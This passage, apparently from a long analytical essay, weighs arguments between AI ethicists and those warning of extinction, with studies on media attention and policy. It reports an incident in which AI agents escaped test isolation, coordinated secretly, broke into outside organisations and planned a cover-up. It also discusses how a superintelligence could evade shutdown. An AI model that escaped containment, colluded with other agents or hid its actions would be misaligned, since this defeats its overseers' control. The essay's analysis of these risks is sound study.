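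This argument is hard to fault as a claim about responsibility, since a company chooses what to train, what to reward, which tools to connect and when to release the result. But the control problem is about whether a system acts on its own, which is a separate question. A dog's owner is responsible for a bite even though nobody told the dog to bite. Unlike a bridge, an agent picks its own steps towards a goal, and its builders may not foresee them.

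The comparison also supports a demand that many safety researchers make. Engineers have to show that a bridge will bear its load before it opens. By the same standard, AI companies would have to show that an agent stays within its limits before they release it. Gebru doubts they could ever do this for a system with no defined purpose, which is a reason to worry about such systems, whatever they are called.

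### Probabilities without a basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish three ways to justify a probability. An insurer counts how often similar houses have burned down. An astronomer can estimate the chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth from physics and the asteroids' orbits, without ever having seen an impact. A forecaster who has neither records nor a theory must rely on personal judgement. There are no past cases of extinction by AI to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate its probability, so estimates of it can rest only on personal judgement.

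Defenders of such estimates often point to forecasters with good records. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that success with common events reveals little about skill with very rare ones. An invented example shows why. Suppose that 100 unrelated disasters each have a 0.1% chance of happening this year, and that a forecaster puts each at 1%, which is ten times too high. The chance that none of them happens is

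0.999^100 = 90%, using the true figure

0.99^100 = 37%, using the forecaster's figure

A year without disasters is only about two and a half times as likely under the true figure as under the exaggerated one, so it would be weak evidence that the forecaster was wrong.

Forecasters also disagree widely about the risk. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on ordinary questions, gave 0.38%. The two groups had months to exchange arguments, but their estimates barely converged.

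Some insiders admit that the risk is hard to estimate. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10–20% within three decades, according to Fortune (2026). Lila Ibrahim, the chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement on extinction but would tell the magazine only that the chance is "not zero". "Anything beyond that is just me guessing," she said. It is also often unclear which outcome people mean. Swoboda and colleagues show that both sides switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk. Their examples include Joy Buolamwini among the critics and Yoshua Bengio among those who warn of existential risk.

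Gebru doesn't give a number of her own. She told Duran that when journalists ask how she knows there are no machine gods, she replies that they are asking the wrong person. This leaves the burden of proof with the people who predict them. That rule is reasonable for a claim about what exists, but less suitable for a decision about safety, where people usually expect the builder to show that a product won't cause a disaster.

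The criticism of the probability estimates is convincing against any policy that would be right if the risk were 10% but wrong if it were 1%. It doesn't support the belief that the danger is small, because an estimate of 0.1% has the same lack of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, which is sound advice but doesn't settle how much such policies should cost. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus denies only that AI will cause human extinction by 2030, and grants that it poses many real risks (Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). His position is easier to defend than a denial that AI could ever cause extinction, because it only requires a view about the next few years.

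### Intelligence and power

The ethicists argue that intelligence is a collection of abilities that no single scale can measure, whereas people who warn of superintelligence often picture one scale running from mice through people to machines far above us. The record of current models supports the ethicists, since the same generation of systems that proves hard theorems has produced machine-learning research that specialists rejected. If intelligence is not one quantity, "far above human" has no clear meaning, and a machine that improves at programming may not improve in judgement.

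A second objection, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise in their later work, is that intelligence does not automatically bring power, the ability to change the world. People today have much the same brains as people who lived in caves, yet they can do vastly more because they have accumulated tools, knowledge and institutions. A fair comparison is therefore between AI and people who use AI, not people without tools. Greater intelligence also helps only so much with some tasks. Elections and wars depend partly on chance, so even a perfect reasoner couldn't predict them much better than a well-trained team.

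Both objections weaken the idea that a machine could become all-powerful simply by thinking harder. They weaken Häggström's version of the extinction argument less, because it requires only the abilities needed to seize control, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. A machine could have these abilities and still be very bad at other things, such as settling a family quarrel. A company can also run thousands of copies of one agent, which might make up for the agent's modest ability.

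The difference between intelligence and power is reassuring only as long as people don't give machines power, since a machine doesn't have to win it by cleverness. A mediocre general commands more force than a brilliant physicist because other people have put him in charge. In the same way, companies can give an agent access to bank accounts, factories or weapons to save money.

### Human frailty

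Many critics say that AI is dangerous only in combination with human weakness. Someone has to believe the hype, leave a flaw uncorrected or use the system for harm. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty, and count as frailties the limits of individuals, such as ignorance and recklessness, and those of organisations and regulators. They reconstruct it as follows:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty contributes.
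2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. People already have other good reasons to reduce those frailties.
4. If both of these things are true, there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or a takeover by AI.

It follows that societies should concentrate on careless developers, gullible buyers and weak regulators, which fits much of what the ethicists recommend. Stricter testing would have helped the people Michigan falsely accused using its fraud-detection software, and it might also prevent worse harm.

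Swoboda and colleagues find the fourth premise weakest, because nobody can know which frailties could lead to extinction without studying how extinction might come about. The critics would also need to explain why societies can't do both kinds of work at once. If they answer that doing both would cost too much, they need evidence about the cost.

The first premise is hard to defend without making it too broad to be useful. Suppose several research groups, each acting sensibly, publish results that become dangerous only when somebody combines them. Perhaps no one was reckless. A defender of the argument can reply that failing to foresee the combination was itself a frailty. But if every oversight counts, every technological disaster involves human frailty by definition, and the premise is no longer a guide to action.

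Swoboda and colleagues add that people may be unable to overcome their weaknesses well enough. They note that leading experts such as Hinton and Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, assess the danger so differently that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. They also say that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligence. That last point persuades only someone who already accepts that a superintelligence could be so dangerous. The objection to the fourth premise doesn't depend on that point, and is enough to defeat the conclusion. A more modest claim still holds, that many precautions against ordinary carelessness would also reduce the chance of catastrophe.

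### Checkpoints

Another common objection is that people would have many opportunities to stop a superintelligence, even if it had terrible goals. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice such a machine and turn it off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from malicious use.

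In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema, Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would have reason to preserve humanity because it would need people to supply its electricity and chips and to build its data centres. They compare this to people's reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. A superintelligence could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which they think is a long way off. They accept that a machine in control of weapons of mass destruction could kill many people, and say that governments should therefore never connect AI to such weapons.

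Swoboda and colleagues list five checkpoints:

- whether to build a superintelligence at all
- whether to give up control of the resources it needs
- whether to automate the whole economy
- whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction
- whether to shut it down once it becomes threatening

They think the last four come too late. A system that exceeds people in nearly every field could earn money on the markets, persuade people to help it, break into protected systems and keep copies of itself in many places. It could also make power grids and banks so dependent on it that switching it off would itself cause a disaster.

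Much of this reply follows from how Swoboda and colleagues define superintelligence. They count persuasion and strategic planning among the fields in which it far exceeds people, so it is hardly surprising that people lose to it. Critics who distinguish intelligence from power doubt that any real system will have all these abilities at once. The four later checkpoints might well stop a machine that was excellent at hacking but couldn't run a chip factory.

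Swoboda and colleagues consider the first checkpoint more promising, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system before they finish it and then agree not to build it. Models have gained abilities that their developers didn't predict, and methods for inspecting them can give plausible but misleading explanations. Competition makes agreement harder. No leading laboratory complied with the pause letter. In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for a slower pace, while Mark Zuckerberg, Donald Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia opposed a broad slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*.

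How much comfort a series of checkpoints gives also depends on whether they would fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five has a 50% chance of failing. If they are independent, the chance that all of them fail is

0.5^5 = 3%

Now suppose that there is a 50% chance of a fierce commercial race, in which each checkpoint fails 90% of the time, and that without a race each fails only 10% of the time. Each checkpoint still has a 50% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all five fail is

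0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 = 30%

Competition could plausibly weaken every checkpoint on the list, since it rewards firms for building first, automating more and granting wider access.

Extinction would indeed require a long series of human decisions, but a checkpoint works only if someone is prepared to stop there. People who rely on Pinker's advice therefore have a reason to want laws that enforce it. The pause letter was an attempt to use the first checkpoint.

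### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor combined several of these doubts into a general account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that it will change the world over decades, through the same slow processes as earlier inventions. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

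Their first main claim is that a sudden jump in what a laboratory's model can do doesn't produce an equally sudden change in the economy. Developers have to turn a new method into a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to rebuild their work around it. The last step is usually the slowest. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Hospitals, courts and banks have further reasons for delay, as mistakes there can do serious harm and the law requires evidence.

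Narayanan and Kapoor deny that people must either align a machine perfectly or be helpless against it. Engineers already manage dangerous systems with audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and fail-safe devices, and the two expect more and more human work to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does. They argue that a system that misunderstood its instructions as badly as the paperclip machine would fail at small jobs long before anyone gave it large ones. Bostrom's treacherous turn is the obvious counterexample, because a deceptive system would do the small jobs well. They treat deception as a problem for engineers to detect and correct, which assumes that tests will usually reveal it.

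They favor resilience, which means preparing society to withstand failures and misuse that nobody prevented. For instance, programmers can repair vulnerable software so that an attack does less harm, whichever model the attacker used. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few licensed developers, because such limits are hard to enforce and concentrate power. If those few developers made a mistake, everyone would depend on the same faulty systems.

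This account shares the ethicists' attention to people and institutions but is much friendlier to the technology. Gebru wants researchers to stop trying to build general systems, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor accept such systems and expect large benefits once society has adapted. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend public measures such as incident reporting. Huang, by contrast, opposes new limits, saying that "safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one", which leaves open who should enforce safety. Andrew Ng, who helped found the Google Brain laboratory, also wants the industry to concentrate on "practical engineering problems".

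Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified the limits of their thesis. In late 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect superhuman AI much sooner. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI, roughly a system that can match people at almost everything. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if it arrived in the near future, that nobody has solved the problem of giving AI reliable goals, and that AI should not control critical systems. They disagree mainly about whether such a system is near, so *AI as Normal Technology* is best read as a forecast that applies only until strong AGI arrives.

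The claim about slow diffusion is also incomplete, because it concerns the time between a model's invention and its wide use, and a laboratory can run thousands of agents before any customer sees them. In 2026 several companies had trouble with agents at that stage.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. It later acknowledged that the agents had got around controls meant to isolate them, and called the incident unprecedented, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (2026).

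OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, including METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* adds that the messages included plans for a cover-up and that the agents were persistent and well coordinated but not superhumanly intelligent.

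Other companies reported smaller incidents. By The Nation's count in September, Anthropic had disclosed intrusions at four other organisations and Meta at one. Anthropic said the first three of its cases occurred in tests it had misconfigured. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also reached a German wiki and RubyGems, a widely used code repository. The researchers who discovered the RubyGems incident said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026) also names Google among the affected companies and reports that OpenAI's agents got into a portal for Australia's public health insurance.

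### Negligence or loss of control

One reading of these events is that the companies were negligent. OpenAI trained agents to attack computers, rewarded them for a score, ran them in large numbers and failed to contain or watch them properly. On this view, saying "the AI escaped" evades the companies' responsibility, just as "the bridge gave way" evades the builders'. The finding about the scoring program fits this reading well, since one would expect a program rewarded for a score to examine how the score is produced. Anthropic's admission about its own tests also supports this reading.

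Others see the incident as an early case of losing control of AI. Nobody told the agents to set up a message board, attack an outside company or hide what they had done, yet hundreds of them did so together. Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 forecast of transformative AI and was one of the researchers behind the METR report, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She feared that later groups of agents would hide their actions better and that companies might conceal the problem, so there might never be another warning this clear. Like all such figures, her percentage is weak because nobody knows how much more would have to happen before a full takeover, but her concern about concealment doesn't depend on it.

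The two readings are mostly compatible, since one explains who was at fault and the other describes what the agents did once the safeguards had failed. People can also take the incident seriously without expecting extinction. In an Atlanta Journal-Constitution column, a former software developer who remains unpersuaded by many predictions of doom writes that the machines broke his longstanding assumption that a program stays in the environment its developers made for it. They only had to be capable enough to get around the restrictions, not conscious.

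The agents' apparent motive doesn't show which reading is right either. A badly designed reward explains why they cared about the scoring program. But safety researchers never claimed that the first dangerous agents would want to rule the world, and instrumental convergence also predicts that a system with a harmless task will seek information and access that help it do the task.

The incident does weaken two of the more confident sceptical statements. People noticed, as Schmidt expected, but the victim noticed first and the developer took a week to trace the attack to itself. Gebru's description of the companies' products as "faulty, unreliable systems" is also only half right here, because the agents did what their makers didn't want but did it competently. On the other hand, nobody died, the agents left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read, and the victim discovered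 the intrusion within days, much as an advocate of resilience would hope. Whether such incidents could lead to extinction remains as uncertain as before.

### Observations that would separate the two

If negligence fully explains the incidents, ordinary engineering should be enough, even for more capable models. But if the incidents are an early loss of control, companies' repairs to the obvious faults should help for a while and then fail.

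| What to observe | Prediction if negligence is the whole explanation | Prediction if control is slipping |
|---|---|---|
| New models behind repaired barriers | Breakouts become rare and stay rare | More capable models get past the repairs |
| Tests that no longer reward intrusion | The behaviour disappears | Agents still seek access that earns them nothing |
| Unrelated work, such as bookkeeping | Agents keep to their permissions | Agents gather extra access in many kinds of task |
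| Agents that can't tell they are under observation | They behave as they do when watched | They break rules more often and hide it |
| An order to stop | Agents stop | Agents delay, evade it or continue elsewhere |

To use such a table, researchers would need rates rather than anecdotes. Ten breakouts in a thousand runs would be alarming, while ordinary safety engineering might be able to handle ten in a billion. Companies would have to report how many agents they ran, for how long and with what permissions, and include both failed and successful attempts. They would also have to date each act, because disclosures continued into September and an intrusion disclosed late may have happened before the repairs.

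The fourth row is the hardest to check, because an agent that recognised a test could behave well in it and make the repairs look successful. Investigators would therefore need to monitor the agents in ways the agents don't know about. The investigators would also have to be independent of the company, because a firm that has just repaired its safeguards has a strong incentive to believe the repair worked.

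## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Many critics add that warnings of extinction do harm, even if nobody can disprove them, by drawing attention away from people AI is already hurting. Gebru has made this complaint since 2023. In a CNN interview from late 2026, described in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she said that the conversation often moves to future autonomous machines and rivalry between countries, leaving discrimination by algorithms, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies in the background.

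"Attention" here can mean how much the public worries, what newspapers print, where research money goes, how legislators spend their time, or which experts they consult. These don't have to change together. A reader can worry about extinction without worrying less about present harms, but a Senate subcommittee that spends a morning on extinction can't use that morning to discuss present harms.

The claim also depends on how much attention present harms would have received otherwise, so a rise in talk of extinction doesn't prove it. Suppose a newspaper prints 40 articles a month about the risks of AI, 36 of them on present harms. After a wave of warnings about extinction, it prints 100, 60 of them on present harms. The share on present harms has fallen from 90% to 60%, but the number has grown by two thirds.

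Meredith Whittaker says in an interview, quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, that AI already threatens low-wage workers, Black people, disabled people and others. She says that waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that the earlier threats didn't matter, and calls it "another way of sitting on our hands while these harms play out". She objects to the order in which people count as victims, so her objection would stand even if talk of extinction had drawn no attention from present harms. But it applies only to those who want to wait, and many people who fear extinction, including Hinton, say that present harms are urgent too.

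### The argument step by step

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial, points out that the question had by then reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. From the editorial and similar pieces, Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as follows:

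1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - hype and investment increase
   - technology executives dominate the debate about policy while they argue for self-regulation
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks
   - political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on AI that may come later
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

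The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address present harms.

Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. AI executives are prominent in the policy debate, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played risks down. Companies also respond to present harms when their reputation is at stake. Google's chief executive, for example, called biased and historically inaccurate images from Gemini "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws against deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic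 risks from the largest models.

Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention isn't always a fixed quantity, and concern about one danger of AI may lead people to look at others. They concede that some trade-offs are possible. For example, someone worried about present harms might prioritize removing biased and toxic text from training data, while someone worried about extinction might find this useless.

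Their replies show that the critics have not proved their case, but not that the case is false. The California example partly supports the critics. Legislators spent time passing SB 1047, a bill about catastrophe, and Newsom then vetoed it. One of his reasons was close to the ethicists' argument: the bill concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as harmful.

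### What headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on public worry. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between the groups that read them.

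Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the difference in ratings between participants who read the extinction headlines and those who read none. The last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons.

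| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
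| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, but this does not seem to have displaced other worries, since most ratings for immediate harm rose slightly or stayed the same. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

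One result does suggest distraction. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce this result, and its figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely. But the designs differed, since participants in the second experiment rated one statement of each kind and those in the third rated all of them. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, a more cautious claim than their title.

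Participants could also rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a foundation that spends money on one can't spend it on the other. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from following months of news coverage. An experiment of this kind can't measure agenda-setting, the process by which newspapers and politicians settle which problems get dealt with at all. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise count the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leave open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

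### What newspapers print

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines 16,312 English-language news articles describing negative effects of AI, from 27 countries. The articles appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the letters of 2023.

| Subject | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Economic harm | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% |
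| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environmental harm | 1.9% |

Existential risk was far from dominating the news, since discrimination alone appeared in nearly twice as many articles. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) likewise finds that journalists put more weight on tangible social harms than researchers do. The environment was more plausibly neglected, appearing in about a quarter as many articles as existential risk. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and less about the environment (0.7% against 2.4%).

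A language model, GPT-4o, sorted the articles, and its performance was modest. Allaham and colleagues compared its labels with 1,060 they had assigned by hand and found that about 15% of its choices were plainly wrong. They could also collect only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls. More importantly, the study's shares are for the whole period, so they can't show whether articles about bias became rarer when the warnings began.

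### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a late 2023 analysis of whether talk of extinction had drawn attention from present harms. Its author works on AI governance and is closer to the safety researchers than to the ethicists. The analysis compares five kinds of evidence from before and after spring 2023, when warnings of extinction became common.

The first evidence comes from policy. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and in the same months members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November is evidence that talk of extinction does draw attention from present harms, because three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers replied that other bodies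 were already handling bias and misinformation.

Google searches are a second source of evidence. Interest in most leading ethicists and their organisations held steady or grew. In a statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.4 in searches for Bender and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates rest on the assumption that nothing unmeasured affected both kinds of search, which the model's author admits is wrong.

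On Twitter, critics such as Bender, Whittaker and Narayanan gained followers faster than before. The Ford Foundation continued to fund Gebru's institute, giving it $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. The last comparison is with environmentalism, where people who study local pollution supposedly don't complain that climate change distracts from it. The author doubts this comparison because hardly anyone who cares about local pollution dismisses climate change.

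The analysis treats each strand of evidence as weak by itself and only the combination as some reason to doubt the distraction claim. It also came too early to rule out an effect on funding, since foundations can take months to decide on a grant and longer to change their priorities. Attention to critics also isn't the same as attention to the harms they study. Broadcasters who invite Bender or Gebru to answer a prediction of doom may give them a large audience but spend the whole interview on that prediction.

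Work on existential risk has received much more money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), whose author doubts the extinction argument, cites more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received for such work, about three times what the ten foundations promised together. That sum would be evidence of distraction only if the donor would otherwise have paid for research on discrimination or similar harms. The paper instead argues that so much money and political interest calls for a correspondingly strong case, and that nobody has made one.

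### What lawmakers did next

Much of the policy evidence from 2023 was soon out of date. After the 2024 election, the Trump administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies, including their protections against present harms. According to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), the administration described these policies as barriers to innovation. It also proposed barring states from regulating AI for ten years, but Congress rejected the proposal. In November 2025 Trump signed an order that lets agencies share federal scientific data with technology companies. Present harms did receive less attention in Washington, but the stated reason was economic, and the people who warn of extinction also lost influence.

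States had passed only one law on AI by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. When Migineishvili and colleagues did their study, 31 states had also set up committees to study AI, and 18 of these had published reports. The researchers compared the risks in those reports with the risks in a large collection of research papers.

| Risk | Research papers that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
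| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 16% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human interests | 48% | 0% |

None of the 18 committees mentioned the danger that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe, while 11 mentioned discrimination. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that talk of extinction draws legislators' attention from present harms. It also shows that lawmakers can neglect a harm without being distracted by talk of extinction, since few committees discussed energy use or the power of large companies. However, the count covers reports rather than laws and includes even brief mentions, and the committees wrote more about AI's benefits than its risks.

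National politicians have shown more interest in extinction, though some share the critics' worry. A committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation. It added that catastrophe was less likely but nobody could rule it out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's view, objects that neither side of the quarrel pays enough attention to poorer countries.

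There is little evidence so far on which experts lawmakers consult. In MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, an Argentine report on her views, Gebru complains that politicians act on companies' press releases instead of asking mathematicians what a result means, and that Senator Bernie Sanders takes less and less time to turn an announcement into a bill. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) classifies the 21 witnesses at six US Senate subcommittee hearings in 2023 and 2024 to find out whom the senators heard and whom they left out. Such a list can show that companies were overrepresented, but showing that talk of extinction was the cause would require a comparison with hearings held before 2023 or on other technologies.

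### Allegiance

Many people believe the claim even though the evidence of lost attention is thin. One explanation is that the two groups are competing for standing more than for press coverage. Campaigners for safer roads rarely complain that talk of drunk drivers distracts from talk of bad brakes, although the two subjects also compete for coverage. The same people usually care about both, and a victory on one makes them more credible on the other. In AI, the people best known for each concern are opponents. A government that acts on the risk of extinction implies that Yudkowsky was right and Gebru was wrong, and may then listen to him on other subjects.

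This would explain why the quarrel is so bitter and why figures on search traffic don't end it. But it makes the ethicists sound less reasonable than they are. Somebody who is convinced that a danger doesn't exist has good grounds to object when it becomes popular, as a food inspector would during a panic over an imaginary poison. She would say that the panic distracts from real contamination, and she might be right even if the number of inspections went up, since inspectors would be looking for the wrong thing. On this view the claim about distraction depends on the earlier disagreement about whether the danger is real. Two people who agreed on how likely extinction is would have little left to argue about here. (Some critics go further and say that companies create the distraction on purpose, which is an accusation about motives.)

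### Attempts to join the two concerns

Some researchers deny that anyone has to choose between addressing present harms and addressing existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI can make other existential risks worse, in addition to the harm it does today. Disinformation, for instance, could leave a country less able to respond to a pandemic. In "Two types of AI existential risk", Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken institutions and public trust until society collapses under a shock it would otherwise have survived.

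An invented calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a society faces ten serious crises in a century, and that each has a 1% chance of ending in permanent collapse. The chance of at least one collapse is

1 − 0.99^10 = 10%

If years of manipulation and surveillance raise the chance for each crisis to 3%, it becomes

1 − 0.97^10 = 26%

The increase in this example comes entirely from the kinds of harm that ethicists study, and no machine escapes human control. But nobody has measured either percentage. The 2022 paper proposes mechanisms and leaves estimates of their likelihood to later work.

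The account gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about present harms. It may not please Whittaker, because a man accused of fraud because of a faulty program deserves help whether or not his case makes the collapse of civilisation more likely. It also does nothing to solve the control problem, so somebody who expects a takeover within ten years would still put most of the available money into solving it.

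Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore argue only that the two communities should work on the same problems, not that they should merge or reconcile their moral views. Communities that stay separate may notice different things. They don't think sharing a conference is enough, because each side can give its talks, ignore the other and even borrow the other's concerns as cover. They suggest workshops built around a stated disagreement, and tests and standards that both sides design. The problems they find in both literatures are a lack of transparency, results that others can't reproduce, and weak governance.

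The most obvious example is a law giving independent auditors a right of access, which would help both people who test hiring software and people who investigate incidents such as the one at Hugging Face. A liability rule that makes developers pay for foreseeable damage would likewise cover both wrongful accusations and break-ins.

Legislators would still have to decide which systems such laws cover, and the two sides have different interests in that choice. A threshold based on computing power would suit people who worry about superintelligence but leave out Michigan's fraud detector and most tenant-screening software, while a law based on use in hiring, housing or welfare would not cover an agent that breaks into another company during a test. Legislators could write both kinds of law, but they would need more time and two sets of inspectors, so the trade-off that Swoboda and colleagues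 concede would return when budgets are set.

### Measuring budgets and agendas

Researchers could test the claim about money by looking at foundations and public agencies that fund both kinds of work and comparing their grants for several years before and after March 2023. A fall in grants for present harms would count as displacement only if the same funders' spending on other social questions didn't also fall. Totals for the whole field would be misleading, because a new donor who funds only work on extinction changes the shares without taking money from anyone.

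Sudden waves of warnings let researchers test whether talk of extinction displaces newspaper coverage of present harms. The statement of 30 May 2023 and Coxon's resignation in September 2026 both put extinction on the front pages within days. If articles about discrimination, surveillance or working conditions became rarer in the following weeks, while coverage of other technology stories held steady, the critics would have a strong case. If the space came from unrelated subjects, they would be wrong about newspapers. Researchers should measure both the number of articles on each subject and its share of coverage, and keep measuring for months to see whether any loss lasted.

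Researchers could run a similar test on legislatures, which publish most of the data it would need. They could count the hours of hearings, the bills that reached a vote and the witnesses for each kind of risk, and compare places where politicians took up extinction early with places where they did not. They should also record what witnesses were asked. Otherwise, an ethicist who testifies for an hour about whether machines will kill everyone would count as evidence of attention to present harms, although she may not have had a chance to mention any.

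## Interests attributed to those who warn of extinction

Some critics believe that warnings of extinction spread because they benefit the people who make them. These critics make four accusations, each of which could be true or false independently of the others: that the warnings advertise AI companies' products, that companies use them to obtain favorable rules, that a few rich donors built the field that produces them, and that individuals gain jobs, book sales or fame from them.

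### How much a motive matters

A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, which means odds of 1 to 9. After hearing a warning, the listener should multiply those odds by

chance of a warning if the model is dangerous ÷ chance of a warning if it is safe

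The table applies this to three speakers, with invented numbers.

| Speaker | Warns if it is dangerous | Warns if it is safe | Ratio | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain or lose | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |
| Profits from alarm | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Loses money by warning | 40% | 4% | 10 | 53% |

The speaker who profits from alarm deserves the least trust, but even this warning raises the estimate a little.

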